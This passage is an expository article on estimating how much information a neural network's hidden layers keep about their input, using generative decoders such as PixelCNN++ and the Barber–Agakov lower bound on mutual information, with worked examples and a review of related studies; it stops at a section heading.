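# Generative decoders as lower bounds on mutual information: measuring what a hidden layer keeps of its input

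## What is measured, and the ideas it rests on

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. An image classifier, for example, takes in the colour values of a picture, combines them in successive layers, and outputs one score per class. The layers between the picture and the scores are the hidden layers, and the numbers that a hidden layer produces for a given picture are its activations. A generative decoder is a second model that researchers train to predict the picture from the activations of one hidden layer, while the classifier stays fixed. If the decoder predicts well on pictures outside its training set, the layer must carry a good deal of information about its input. Researchers can use the quality of these predictions to calculate a proven lower bound on the mutual information between the layer and the input.

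*Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (Nash, Kushman and Williams, 2019) studies a kind of small image classifier. It has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the picture, then a third layer of 256 units, and then the class scores. One version sorts CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, into ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so 3,072 numbers go in and 256 come out of layer 3. How much of the picture do those 256 numbers keep, and is the missing part the texture of a dog's fur, the colour of the grass, or the dog's place in the frame?

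Counting the units in layer 3 does not show how much of the input it keeps. The layer could keep nearly everything, because real-valued activations can in principle store a lot of detail in few numbers, or nearly nothing, because the task needs only a label for one of ten classes. Nash and colleagues call it conventional wisdom that networks trained on labels throw away what their task does not need, but exactly what each layer keeps is generally unknown.

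### Entropy and mutual information

"Information" has a technical and fairly narrow sense here. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes, builds it up from single events. An event of probability p carries log 1/p of information, so a rare event carries more than a common one and a certain event carries none. The entropy of a random quantity x is the average of this over its possible values:

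H(x) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x)

Entropy is the average uncertainty about x before x is observed. Its unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.443 bits.

A fair die has six equally likely faces, so its entropy is log₂ 6, about 2.585 bits. Suppose somebody rolls it out of sight and reports only "odd" or "even". Either report leaves three equally likely faces, an uncertainty of log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. Call the report h. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over the possible reports, is the conditional entropy H(x|h), and the mutual information is the difference:

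I(x;h) = H(x) − H(x|h) = 2.585 − 1.585 = 1 bit

For a network, x is the picture and h, the representation, is the activations of one hidden layer. These activations are a report on the picture, usually a much more informative one than "odd".

These are averages over a population of pictures, so the mutual information describes a layer together with a data set. The same classifier, with the same weights, would give a different value for handwritten digits than for photographs. The measure also doesn't account for how important the information is. A 32-by-32 colour picture with 256 levels per colour value has an entropy of at most 24,576 bits (real photographs have far less, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other). Its class label, if there are a thousand classes, has an entropy of at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. A layer could lose those 10 bits, making the classifier useless,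 with hardly any change in the total.

The formulas also assume that x takes one of a finite number of values. Nash and colleagues point out that the mutual information is generally infinite when the inputs are continuous and the network has no randomness. They avoid this by using digital images, whose colour values are whole numbers.

One more quantity compares two probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a forecast q from the truth p is

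D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log p(x)/q(x)

After the report "odd", the true probabilities of 1, 3 and 5 are a third each. If a forecaster puts a half on 1 and a quarter each on 3 and 5, the KL divergence of the forecast from the truth is 0.082 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Swapping the two distributions in this example gives 0.085 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if the forecaster rules out a face that can come up. A decoder forecasts pictures, and it yields only a lower bound on mutual information because of its KL divergence from the truth.

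### Later layers cannot add information

The data processing inequality is the one theorem about depth that holds for every network. If the representation h₂ depends on the input only through an earlier representation h₁, then

I(x;h₂) ≤ I(x;h₁)

Scarlett's proof has two steps. Learning h₁ on top of h₂ cannot increase the average uncertainty about x, so H(x|h₂) ≥ H(x|h₁,h₂). And since h₂ comes from h₁ alone, it adds no information about x once h₁ is known, so H(x|h₁,h₂) = H(x|h₁). In the die example, no calculation on the word "odd" can recover the 5.

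The condition still holds if there is random noise between the layers. But a connection that skips h₁ and feeds the input into h₂ breaks the chain, so the inequality no longer applies to that pair of layers.

The two sides are equal when the step from h₁ to h₂ is one-to-one, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* (2016) explains. A layer that gives every possible picture its own pattern of activations has therefore lost no information, however scrambled the pattern, even if the activations for two pictures differ only in the seventh decimal place. So the true mutual information can be far higher than what a practical decoder recovers, and a layer that makes the class easy to read off may well hold less information than the raw pixels.

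### Inversion by search

The older way to find out what a layer keeps is to reconstruct a picture from it and look. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this by search. They started from random noise, ran it through the network, compared its activations with those of the original picture, and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to bring the two closer. In symbols, they looked for the picture x that minimises

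‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ R(x)

where Φ(x) stands for the activations of the candidate picture and Φ₀ for the target activations. R is a penalty on pictures that look unlike photographs, in this case on extreme pixel values and on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. Versions of the search go back to the 1980s, but those did not use such a penalty.

They mainly studied a close copy of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The first few layers were practically invertible. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers still looked like photographs of the same scene, but they grew fuzzier in deeper layers. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers were arrangements of parts that resembled the original without matching it. For example, a picture of a flamingo came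 back as several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes.

The error figures are harder to interpret because the search measures error between activations, not between pictures. A low error means that the picture it finds and the original produce nearly the same activations. For a layer of only 1,000 numbers, a great many pictures do this, and most of them look like noise to a person. At the settings that Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred, the last layer had the lowest error of all, 8.5 percent of the typical distance between two pictures' activations, but this does not by itself show that it is the easiest layer to invert. With a weaker penalty, the error fell further, to 5.3 percent, and the pictures stopped resembling natural images. Much of the results' resemblance to photographs therefore comes from the penalty.

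Repeated searches give some idea of the range of pictures that fit the same numbers. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five quite different pictures that all fit the same 1,000 numbers. But the search does not draw pictures in proportion to how often they occur in the world, so we can't tell whether a given picture is typical or rare, or calculate the conditional entropy from the results.

### Inversion by pixel error

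In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet to reconstruct the input image from that layer's activations, minimising the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original. The error is now in the pixels, which is the error we want to measure. The decoder also learns what photographs look like from the training data, so nobody has to design a penalty by hand.

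On pictures outside the training set, the error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Even so, the decoder recovered colours and the rough positions of objects from every layer, including the final class scores. When Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and to blue, the class scores were still enough to recover the colour. This test used only one photograph, but its result is hard to explain if the decoder had simply learned that apples are red. Setting the five largest class scores to zero did little damage to the reconstruction, which shows that most of this detail was in the small scores of the unlikely classes.

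Search had failed to recover colour and position at the same depth of nearly the same network. The decoder's success is stronger evidence than the search's failure, because if a decoder gets the colours of unfamiliar pictures right, the activations must contain some information about colour. A search may get the colours wrong even when the activations contain them. Many other pictures fit the activations almost as well, and the search may settle on one of these because it has only a generic preference for smooth pictures to guide it.

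The weakness of the pixel-error method is blur, and the blur follows from the objective. Fix a representation h, and let m be the average of all pictures that produce it, each weighted by its probability. For any output f that the decoder might give,

E‖x − f‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − f‖²

where E is the average over those pictures. Only the last term depends on f, and it vanishes when f = m. The best possible decoder therefore puts out the average picture. If a layer has kept the fact that the image shows a seven but not where the seven stands, the average is a smear of sevens in every position, which is not a picture of a seven at all.

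Different states of knowledge can also produce the same average. For the die, the best guess by squared error is 3 whether the report is "odd", "two, three or four" or "exactly three". Pictures are a little more informative because blur indicates some uncertainty, and Dosovitskiy and Brox read the amount of blur as a sign of how much variation the layer ignores. Nash and colleagues accept that reading but call it coarse, because it does not show which inputs the layer confuses. Later inversion networks added training objectives that reward sharp, realistic output. Their pictures look much better, but the networks still return only one picture per representation.

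Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted some hand-designed features, including a description of edge directions computed from greyscale copies of the pictures. The decoder still often chose the right colours, such as green for grass and blue for sky, though it left some areas grey and sometimes chose the wrong colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox write that such features contain no colour information, which is not quite right by the definition of mutual information. Outlines that look like grass reduce the uncertainty about colour for anyone who has seen grass, and that reduction counts towards I(x;h). But the outlines cannot distinguish a green lawn from the same lawn dyed purple, and the green in the reconstruction comes from what the decoder learned about lawns in general. A convincing reconstruction always combines information from the features with what the decoder learned in training.

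### A distribution instead of a picture

The solution is a decoder that assigns a probability q(x|h) to every possible picture given the representation, rather than producing a single picture. Squared error is a restricted case of this. As Nash and colleagues note, minimising it amounts to fitting a distribution in which every pixel varies independently around its mean, by the same amount everywhere. Photographs do not vary like that, since thousands of pixels change together if, for example, a dog moves to the left.

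van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*, had a model that could represent such joint changes. It predicts a picture pixel by pixel, each from the pixels above and to the left of it and from h, and the product of these predictions is an exact probability for the whole picture. In one experiment h came from a network trained to place photographs of the same person close together. Given the representation of a single unfamiliar face, the decoder generated many new portraits with that person's features, in different poses and under different lighting. What stays constant across such samples is a fair guess at what the representation fixes, and what varies is a guess at what it leaves open. It is only a guess, since the samples come from the decoder's distribution and not from the true one. Van den Oord and colleagues remarked in passing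 that the same set-up could serve to analyse the layers of a network, and Nash and colleagues then did so with an improved version, PixelCNN++.

Such a decoder produces samples and also gives the probability it assigned to the original picture. Averaging the logarithm of that probability over many pictures gives the lower bound on mutual information. Sample quality and this average need not improve together. When van den Oord and colleagues gave their model the class label of each ImageNet picture, the samples looked far better, but the average log-probability hardly changed. One should expect such a small change, because the label supplies only about ten of the thousands of bits in a picture.

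The method was first used for measurement in a dispute over whether networks compress their inputs during training. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that hidden layers first gain and then lose information about the input. Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the loss depends on the type of network. Nash and colleagues then trained decoders at successive stages of a classifier's training to test whether the loss occurred.

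## Deriving the lower bound and checking its assumptions

A few lines of algebra turn a decoder's average log-probability into a lower bound on mutual information. The algebra rests on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, which has a short proof. In natural logarithms, log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive number t. Setting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over p gives

−D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log q(x)/p(x) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0

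The last step relies on the probabilities in q adding up to no more than 1.

### The derivation

Fix one representation h. Let p(x|h) be the true distribution of the pictures that produce h, and q(x|h) the decoder's distribution. Their divergence cannot be negative, so

Σ p(x|h) log p(x|h) − Σ p(x|h) log q(x|h) ≥ 0

Now average over all representations. The first term becomes −H(x|h), and the second becomes the decoder's average log-probability for the true picture, E[log q(x|h)]. Rearranged, this is

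−H(x|h) ≥ E[log q(x|h)]

Adding H(x) to both sides gives the bound:

I(x;h) = H(x) − H(x|h) ≥ H(x) + E[log q(x|h)]

None of these steps requires the decoder to be any good. A bad decoder gives a low bound, but still a true one.

The inequality comes from dropping the average divergence. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, keep it in and write an equation:

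I(x;h) = H(x) + E[log q(x|h)] + E[D(p(x|h)‖q(x|h))]

The last term is the gap between the mutual information and its lower bound. It is zero only if the decoder's distribution over inputs matches the true one for almost every representation.

This is the Barber–Agakov bound, which Barber and Agakov (2003) proposed in *The IM Algorithm* as a practical tool for designing codes. In their setup, a sender encodes x, a channel adds noise, and a receiver decodes the result. They wanted the encoder that transmits the most information, but the true mutual information was too hard to compute, so they maximised the bound instead. Their algorithm improves the encoder and the decoder in turn, holding the other fixed each time. In one test, they encoded 196-pixel images of handwritten 1s and 8s using seven noisy on-off units modelled on neurons. In another, they compared decoders for CDMA, a scheme in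 which many mobile phones transmit at once and the base station has to separate their signals. Each phone sends one random bit, so H(x) in bits is the number of phones, and the bound can be calculated as an absolute figure.

The bound is still in use. For example, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) proves it again for work on reward models, which score a language model's answers.

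Nash and colleagues use only half of the algorithm, training the decoder but leaving the encoder, which is the classifier, unchanged. I(x;h) and H(x) are therefore fixed, so a better decoder raises the bound only by shrinking the gap. If two decoders for the same layer give different bounds, the higher bound is closer to the true mutual information, and the bounds differ by exactly as much as the gaps do.

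### An example with eight values

Let x be a whole number from 1 to 8, each equally likely, so H(x) is 3 bits. Suppose a layer records only which of the pairs {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {7,8} contains x. Knowing the pair leaves two equally likely values, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so this "pair layer" holds 3 − 1 = 2 bits about x.

A perfect decoder puts a probability of 0.5 on each member of the correct pair. Its average log-probability is log₂ 0.5 = −1, so the bound is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the true value. Another decoder puts 0.4 on each member of the pair and spreads the other 0.2 over the remaining six numbers. Its average log-probability is log₂ 0.4, or about −1.32, so the bound drops to 1.68 bits. A decoder that ignores h and gives every number a probability of 1/8 gets a bound of 3 − 3 = 0, even though h still carries 2 bits about the input.

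The bound can be negative. If a decoder confuses the pairs and assigns probability 0.4 to each member of a wrong pair, the true number gets 1/30 and the bound is about −1.9 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so a negative bound just means that the decoder is bad. Barber and Agakov got a few negative bounds in their mobile phone experiment and left them out of the plot.

Now take a "scrambled layer" that gives each of the eight numbers its own pattern of activations. It holds all 3 bits, but suppose that the decoder can't work out which pattern belongs to which number, so that its best policy is to give every number 1/8. Its bound is 0. (With eight numbers, any sensible decoder would memorise the code. With photographs, the code has far more entries than any training set, so the decoder needs some regularity that its architecture can pick up.)

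| Layer | Decoder | True information (bits) | Bound (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.5 on each member | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pair | 0.4 on each member | 2 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| Pair | ignores h | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Scrambled | cannot read the code | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With the cautious decoder, the bound is 1.68 bits higher for the pair layer than for the scrambled layer, although the pair layer holds 1 bit less information about the input. If both layers belong to one network without skip connections, the scrambled layer must come first, because under the data processing inequality a later layer cannot hold more information about the input than an earlier one. The bound would then rise with depth while the information fell. The inequality applies to the true values, not to estimates of them. Geiger (2020) uses this distinction in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*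 to explain the apparent violations that several groups have reported.

The same effect occurs with codes that were not designed to be awkward. In *Variational Information Maximization in Gaussian Channels*, Agakov and Barber (2004) worked out the bound for a decoder that reconstructs x as a linear function of a noisy code. When the noise was equally strong in every direction, the best achievable bound was the same whatever non-linear function the encoder applied to its input, and no higher than for a linear encoder. They called these results "somewhat disappointing" and went on to look for a better decoder.

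### Comparing two layers

Subtracting the equation for one layer from the equation for another removes H(x) and leaves

bound₁ − bound₂ = (I₁ − I₂) − (gap₁ − gap₂)

For the pair layer with the cautious decoder and the scrambled layer, this is 1.68 = (2 − 3) − (0.32 − 3).

Poole and colleagues write that even when H(x) is unknown, we can still compare how much information different variables carry about x. Nash and colleagues do this by reporting only the average log-probability for each layer, because they want to know how the information changes from layer to layer, not its absolute value. H(x) can be dropped because it is the same for both layers being compared, but the gaps remain. The comparison is sound only if the two gaps are equal or we know by how much they differ. Giving both layers the same decoder architecture and the same amount of training does not make the gaps equal, because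 the architecture may suit one layer's code much better than the other's.

Ranking the two layers correctly takes somewhat less knowledge. If layer 1 has the higher bound, it holds more information whenever gap₂ is smaller than bound₁ − bound₂, however large gap₁ is. An upper bound on the information in layer 2 would therefore be enough, provided it is below bound₁.

*Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives an upper bound on the mutual information that uses the same decoder and exceeds the true value by the divergence in the other direction, D(q‖p). It can't be used here because computing it requires the true joint probability of a picture and its representation, which nobody has for photographs. For a deterministic network, the bound would also be infinite if the decoder gave any probability to a picture that does not produce h, and practical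 image decoders give some probability to every picture. Nash and colleagues concede that they don't know how well a given decoder represents the true distribution, so they don't know the gap between the lower bound and the true mutual information.

### Conditions on the data and the decoder

The E in the bound is an average over the whole population of pictures. In practice, researchers average over a test set, so sampling error can push the estimate above or below the true information.

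The test pictures also have to be new to the decoder. A decoder that has memorised its training pictures could give each of them a probability close to 1, which would put the average log-probability near 0 and the supposed bound near H(x). The layer would only need to carry enough information to distinguish the training pictures. For 50,000 pictures, 16 bits are enough, but the calculated bound would be thousands of bits. Testing on pictures used to decide when to stop training the decoder can also inflate the bound, though usually by much less.

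H(x) and the average log-probability must refer to the same population. Any decoder is allowed, since the proof works for any q. Suppose we test the perfect decoder for the pair layer only on 1s and 2s. Its average log-probability is still −1, and adding the old 3 bits gives 2 bits. But the pair layer gives the same report for every input in this population, so the report conveys nothing about x. The correct H(x) is 1 bit, which makes the bound 0.

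For the same reason, comparisons that leave out H(x) must use the same data set, resolution and cropping. If x ranged over sixteen numbers and the layer still recorded the pair, it would hold 3 bits instead of 2, but the perfect decoder's average log-probability would still be −1. An absolute figure requires estimating H(x) with a second model, which has errors of its own.

The decoder's probabilities must add up to no more than 1, because the proof that KL divergence is never negative assumes this. If a decoder assigned probability 0.8 to each member of the pair, the formula would give 3 + log₂ 0.8, or 2.68 bits, for a layer that holds only 2 bits. Autoregressive models always meet this condition because they multiply probabilities from distributions that each add up to 1.

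Many other estimators of mutual information don't use a proper decoder. They train a network to score each combination of picture and representation, and turning these scores into probabilities requires a normalising constant that involves every possible picture. Poole and colleagues show that if this constant is estimated from a limited batch, as in a popular method called MINE, the result may be neither a lower nor an upper bound. A contrastive estimator, which has to pick the true partner out of K candidates, gives a valid lower bound, but one that can never exceed log K. With 1,024 candidates the limit is 10 bits, which is not much use for a layer that may hold thousands. The bound from a PixelCNN-type decoder has no such limit, though the decoder is slow and needs a lot of computation.

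### Continuous inputs

The derivation also assumes that its quantities are finite. Suppose that x can be any real number between 0 and 1, and that a layer copies it exactly into h. The first binary digit of h gives 1 bit about x, the first ten digits give 10 bits, and the digits never end, so the mutual information is infinite.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that in a network without randomness, almost every choice of weights gives every layer infinite information about the input, even if the layer is very narrow. Their theorem covers inputs with a continuous distribution and activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid and the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values without removing them. The ordinary ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so it can send a whole range of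 inputs to one output. The theorem therefore need not hold for networks that use it, or for networks with step functions.

When the mutual information is infinite, a finite lower bound on it is still correct, but the gap between the two is infinite, and the bound's value depends only on the decoder and the data. Amjad and Geiger advise against estimating mutual information at all in this situation.

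Nash and colleagues use digital pictures because their entropy H(x) is finite, and I(x;h) cannot exceed H(x). The file format, not the network, makes I(x;h) finite here. The same photographs stored at 16 bits per colour value would have a higher entropy, and the same layer could hold more information about them.

The alternative is to add random noise to the activations, which obscures their later digits. Amjad and Geiger note that any noise with a continuous distribution makes the information finite. The size of the noise largely determines the result. If h is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise has a width of 1/1,024, h holds about 10 bits. Halving the noise adds another bit, and so does doubling the activations, even if the next layer halves them again and the network's output does not change. Unless the network itself runs with this noise, the result describes a noisy copy of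 the layer that the network does not use for classification.

### The argument from distinct representations

With digital pictures, the true information is finite, but it may hardly ever change. A deterministic layer, one without randomness, loses information only if two or more possible pictures produce exactly the same activations. Amjad and Geiger point out that I(x;h) can change during training only when pictures merge in this way or when merged pictures separate. Otherwise, the weights may change a lot, and thousands of pictures may crowd into a small region of activation space, without changing the true information.

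Geiger argues that merging is rare in practice. A data set is tiny compared with the space of possible pictures, and most activation functions are strictly increasing over at least part of their range. Two given pictures would normally have identical activations in every unit only if the weights happened to satisfy an exact condition, and he holds that almost all weights do not. If all N pictures in a data set have distinct representations and are equally likely, every layer carries log N of information about which picture was the input. For 50,000 pictures this is about 15.6 bits, both before and after training.

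By the difference identity, I₁ − I₂ is then about zero, and bound₁ − bound₂ is gap₂ − gap₁. The bounds differ because one layer is easier to decode than another, or because the same layer has become harder to decode after more training, even though no information has been lost. Geiger concludes that a fall in the estimate for a deterministic network during training cannot be a loss of information in the technical sense. For most estimators he has a good alternative explanation, which is that the activations have shrunk or clustered. For estimates from generative decoders he considers this connection unclear.

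For language models, the claim about distinct representations is a theorem. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) consider the activations at the last token of a prompt, a token being a word or piece of a word. For any two different prompts, they treat the squared distance between the two sets of activations as a function of the model's weights. The model's components are smooth enough that this function must be zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore fall outside that zero-volume set with probability 1, and they prove that gradient descent does not move the weights into it.

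They also looked for collisions directly by comparing the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six language models. No two were identical, though some were very close. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

Another experiment shows how much the choice of decoder matters. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to recover 20-token prompts from the activations at every position in the small language model GPT-2. Their own method, which runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed activations, recovered all 100 prompts exactly. An older gradient-based method, designed to find approximate prompts, recovered none. Neither method produces a log-probability, so neither gives a bound, but a researcher with only the older method might easily have concluded that the activations had lost the text.

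### Where distinctness fails

The proof for language models needs smooth activation functions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave its extension to image models open. The classifiers of Nash and colleagues use ReLUs and max pooling, which are not smooth. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so the patches (5, 3, 2, 1) and (5, 2, 2, 1) both become 5. A ReLU turns every negative value into zero. Two pictures can therefore stay merged over a whole range of weights, so the claim that "almost all weights" keep them apart does not carry over automatically. But a change to one pixel affects many overlapping filters, and all of these effects have to disappear for the pictures to merge. Merging is thus more plausible for pictures that differ in one faint pixel than for two different photographs in a data set.

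Finite precision is another limit. In exact arithmetic, tanh 10 and tanh 12 are different numbers, but both round to 1 in the 32-bit format that neural networks commonly use. A saturated unit, whose inputs lie on the flat part of the curve, can therefore give the same output for inputs that would have different outputs in exact arithmetic. Coarser number formats can make this worse, although Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they stored the weights of several language models in 8 or 4 bits.

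Precision also limits how much information a layer can hold. Ten class scores of 32 bits each can form at most 2³²⁰ patterns, so they can hold at most 320 bits about the picture. The entropy of a CIFAR-10 photograph is almost certainly much higher, so much of the information must be lost before the class scores. This is consistent with what Geiger says about data sets, because telling 10,000 test pictures apart takes only about 13.3 bits. But the bound of Nash and colleagues concerns the whole population of photographs from which the test pictures are drawn, and for that population the true information can fall substantially with depth. For the 256 units of layer 3 the limit is 8,192 bits, which is too high to show whether any information has been lost by that layer.

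These ceilings stay fixed during training, so they cannot explain a bound that falls between an early and a late stage. For the mutual information itself to fall, some pictures that had different activations at the early stage would have to share the same activations at the late one. Comparing activations pair by pair, as Nikolaou and colleagues did for prompts, can reveal such mergers in a test set but cannot rule them out for other pictures. The decoder's score cannot show whether pictures have merged, because it can also fall when their activations move too close together for the decoder to separate.

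## Choosing, conditioning and training the decoder

Any decoder that gives proper probabilities yields a valid bound, but a weak decoder yields one too loose to be of much use. Nash and colleagues chose PixelCNN++ as their decoder. Darlow and Storkey (2019), who were working on the same question at the same time with a larger classifier, also used it in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*. Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) had designed the model in *PixelCNN++* to generate small photographs, and its log-probability on CIFAR-10 was the best published by then.

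### How PixelCNN++ scores a picture

PixelCNN++ goes through a picture row by row, from left to right, and predicts each pixel from h and the pixels before it. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the chain rule of probability gives

q(x|h) = q(x₁|h) · q(x₂|x₁,h) · … · q(x₁₀₂₄|x₁,…,x₁₀₂₃,h)

The product of the pixel probabilities is a proper probability distribution over pictures, as the bound requires, and a picture's log-probability is the sum of its 1,024 pixel log-probabilities.

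A single convolutional network calculates all the factors. An ordinary convolutional filter covers the pixel to be predicted and those on every side of it, so the network could copy that pixel's value. PixelCNN models therefore mask their filters, setting to zero every weight that would give the network access to the current pixel or a later one. Scoring an existing picture takes one pass through the network, because all the earlier pixels are already known, while generating a new picture takes 1,024 passes.

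Stacking many layers with simple masks creates a blind spot above and to the right of the current pixel, which can cover up to a quarter of the area the network should use. Van den Oord and colleagues removed this blind spot by splitting the network into two streams, one for the rows above and one for the current row. PixelCNN++ keeps that design.

The original PixelCNN produced 256 separate probabilities for each colour value. Nothing in this format marks 128 as a neighbour of 127, so the network has to learn that from examples. It can also learn to give zero probability to a value that never occurs in training, and a single zero of this kind on a test picture would push the bound down to minus infinity. Salimans and colleagues instead assumed an underlying continuous intensity that is rounded to the nearest whole number. They modelled this intensity as a mixture of K logistic distributions,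 which are bell-shaped and much like Gaussians. The probability of the colour value v is then

P(v) = Σₖ πₖ [σ((v + 0.5 − μₖ)/sₖ) − σ((v − 0.5 − μₖ)/sₖ)]

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), μₖ is the centre of component k, sₖ its width and πₖ its weight. For the end values 0 and 255, the outer limit moves out to infinity, so the 256 probabilities add up to exactly 1.

A single component with centre 128 and width 2 gives the value 128 a probability of σ(0.25) − σ(−0.25), or about 0.124. The loss is then 3.0 bits if the true value is 128 and 5.5 bits if it is 134. Halving the width lowers the loss for 128 to 2.0 bits but raises the loss for 134 to 8.6. The network therefore scores best when its predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors. Several components together can represent cases such as the edge of a roof, where the next pixel is probably either roof or sky and almost certainly nothing in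 between. Salimans and colleagues found about five components enough, and Nash and colleagues used ten for colour pictures.

The three colours of a pixel depend on one another, and PixelCNN++ handles this with simple arithmetic. It predicts red first. The centre of each green component then shifts in proportion to the actual red value r, and the centre of each blue component shifts with both r and the green value g:

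μ_green = m_green + αr

μ_blue = m_blue + βr + γg

The network outputs α, β and γ along with the other parameters. All three colour channels use the same mixture component, so if a pixel could show either roof or sky, its sampled colour can't combine the red of one with the blue of the other.

The full network has six blocks of five residual layers (layers that add a correction to their input instead of replacing it). The first half shrinks its internal maps from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8, which brings distant parts of the picture together, and the second half enlarges them again. Short-cut connections carry fine detail from the first half to the second, and without them the model failed to train. On CIFAR-10, without h, the model reached 2.92 bits per dimension, which is the negative log-probability of a picture in bits divided by its number of colour values (3,072).

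### How the representation enters the decoder

Each residual layer of the decoder computes a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers, one grid per filter. If h is a plain list of numbers, like the 256 activations of layer 3 in the classifier of Nash and colleagues, the decoder multiplies it by a learned matrix V and adds the result to the maps:

a = W ∗ y + Vh

Here y stands for the incoming maps and W ∗ y for the masked convolution. Vh contains one bias per map, which the layer adds at every position in that map. Each residual layer has its own V.

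A convolutional layer's activations form a stack of maps. The decoder resizes them to fit its own maps and applies the same small matrix at each position (a 1×1 convolution), which produces a bias that varies with position. One of the layers that Darlow and Storkey measured has 32 maps of 16 by 16. PixelCNN++ works at widths of 32, 16 and 8, so they used learned filters to enlarge these maps for some decoder layers, shrink them for others and keep their size for the rest.

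Both routes limit what the decoder can read from h. All of h enters as a weighted sum, so if the classifier stores information in a complicated combination of activations, the decoder's later layers have to extract it while also modeling the pixels.

The list route also has a problem with position. Van den Oord and colleagues write that using the same bias everywhere is appropriate as long as h contains information about what is in the picture and not where. Nash and colleagues used such biases for layer 3 and the class scores, which may well contain positions. To use the information that a dog is on the left, the decoder must first determine where it is in the picture, presumably from the edges. This is possible, since some of Nash and colleagues' samples did put handwritten digits in the right place, but it takes up capacity.

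With maps, the difficulty comes from the decoder's masked filters, which pass information only to later positions. The decoder adds each activation at its matching position in the picture, so activations for the bottom right corner cannot help to predict a pixel at the top left, apart from what the resizing blends together. Little is lost if each activation mainly describes its own patch. But if the classifier had moved information about one corner to another, the decoder could miss it entirely.

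In the Nash classifier, h changes from maps to a list between the second and third layers, so a difference between the bounds for these layers reflects the change in how h enters the decoder as well as any change in what h contains. Nash and colleagues also varied dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting. They used a rate of 0.1 in the first-layer decoders for colour pictures and 0.5 in all the others, and also applied dropout to the projected h for layer 3 on CIFAR-10. Such tuning is legitimate, but it is another reason not to assume that the gaps between the bounds and the true mutual information are equal.

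### Training one decoder per layer and stage

Darlow and Storkey studied a ResNet classifier with 21 residual layers. They measured it at four points that no skip connection bypasses, so the data processing inequality applies. They also trained the same network as an autoencoder, to reproduce its input instead of classifying it.

They first train the network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. At chosen epochs, they freeze its weights and train a new PixelCNN++ decoder for each of the four layers. To train each decoder, they run a second set of pictures through the frozen network and pair each picture with its representation at that layer. They then average the decoder's log-probability over a third set of pictures.

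The network's training set, the decoder's training set and the evaluation set must come from the same population and must not overlap. A network may respond unusually to its own training pictures, and a decoder trained on those responses would do worse on new pictures. The evaluation pictures must also be new to the decoder, or the bound may not hold. Three separate sets require a lot of data. Darlow and Storkey considered CIFAR-10 too small and ImageNet too difficult, so they used CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs. They divided its 270,000 pictures into three sets of 90,000.

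Decoder training should stop when the log-probability on held-out pictures no longer improves. Strictly, the held-out pictures should form a fourth set, perhaps taken from those allotted to the decoder.

In practice, both studies ran out of time first. Darlow and Storkey stopped training their decoders after 250 epochs, while the decoders were still improving. Each run had taken about 15 days on one graphics processor. At that rate, measuring four layers at five stages of training would take about 300 days on one processor.

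Nash and colleagues saved time by using a smaller decoder, with three residual layers per block instead of five. It had 64 filters per layer for MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, and 196 for colour pictures. For MNIST they also went back to 256 separate probabilities, which worked much better. They allowed at most 250,000 weight updates and planned to stop earlier if the validation score levelled off, but the score generally kept improving to the end.

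A decoder that has not finished training still gives a true lower bound, but it can distort comparisons between layers. If one layer's decoder learns faster than another's, stopping both after the same number of updates leaves different gaps between each bound and the true mutual information, so part of the difference between the bounds comes from learning speed. Darlow and Storkey acknowledge that they cannot directly measure how tight their bound is. They treat the result as an estimate of the information that a PixelCNN++ can use, and leave experiments with weaker or altered decoders to later work.

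### Which other decoders give a bound

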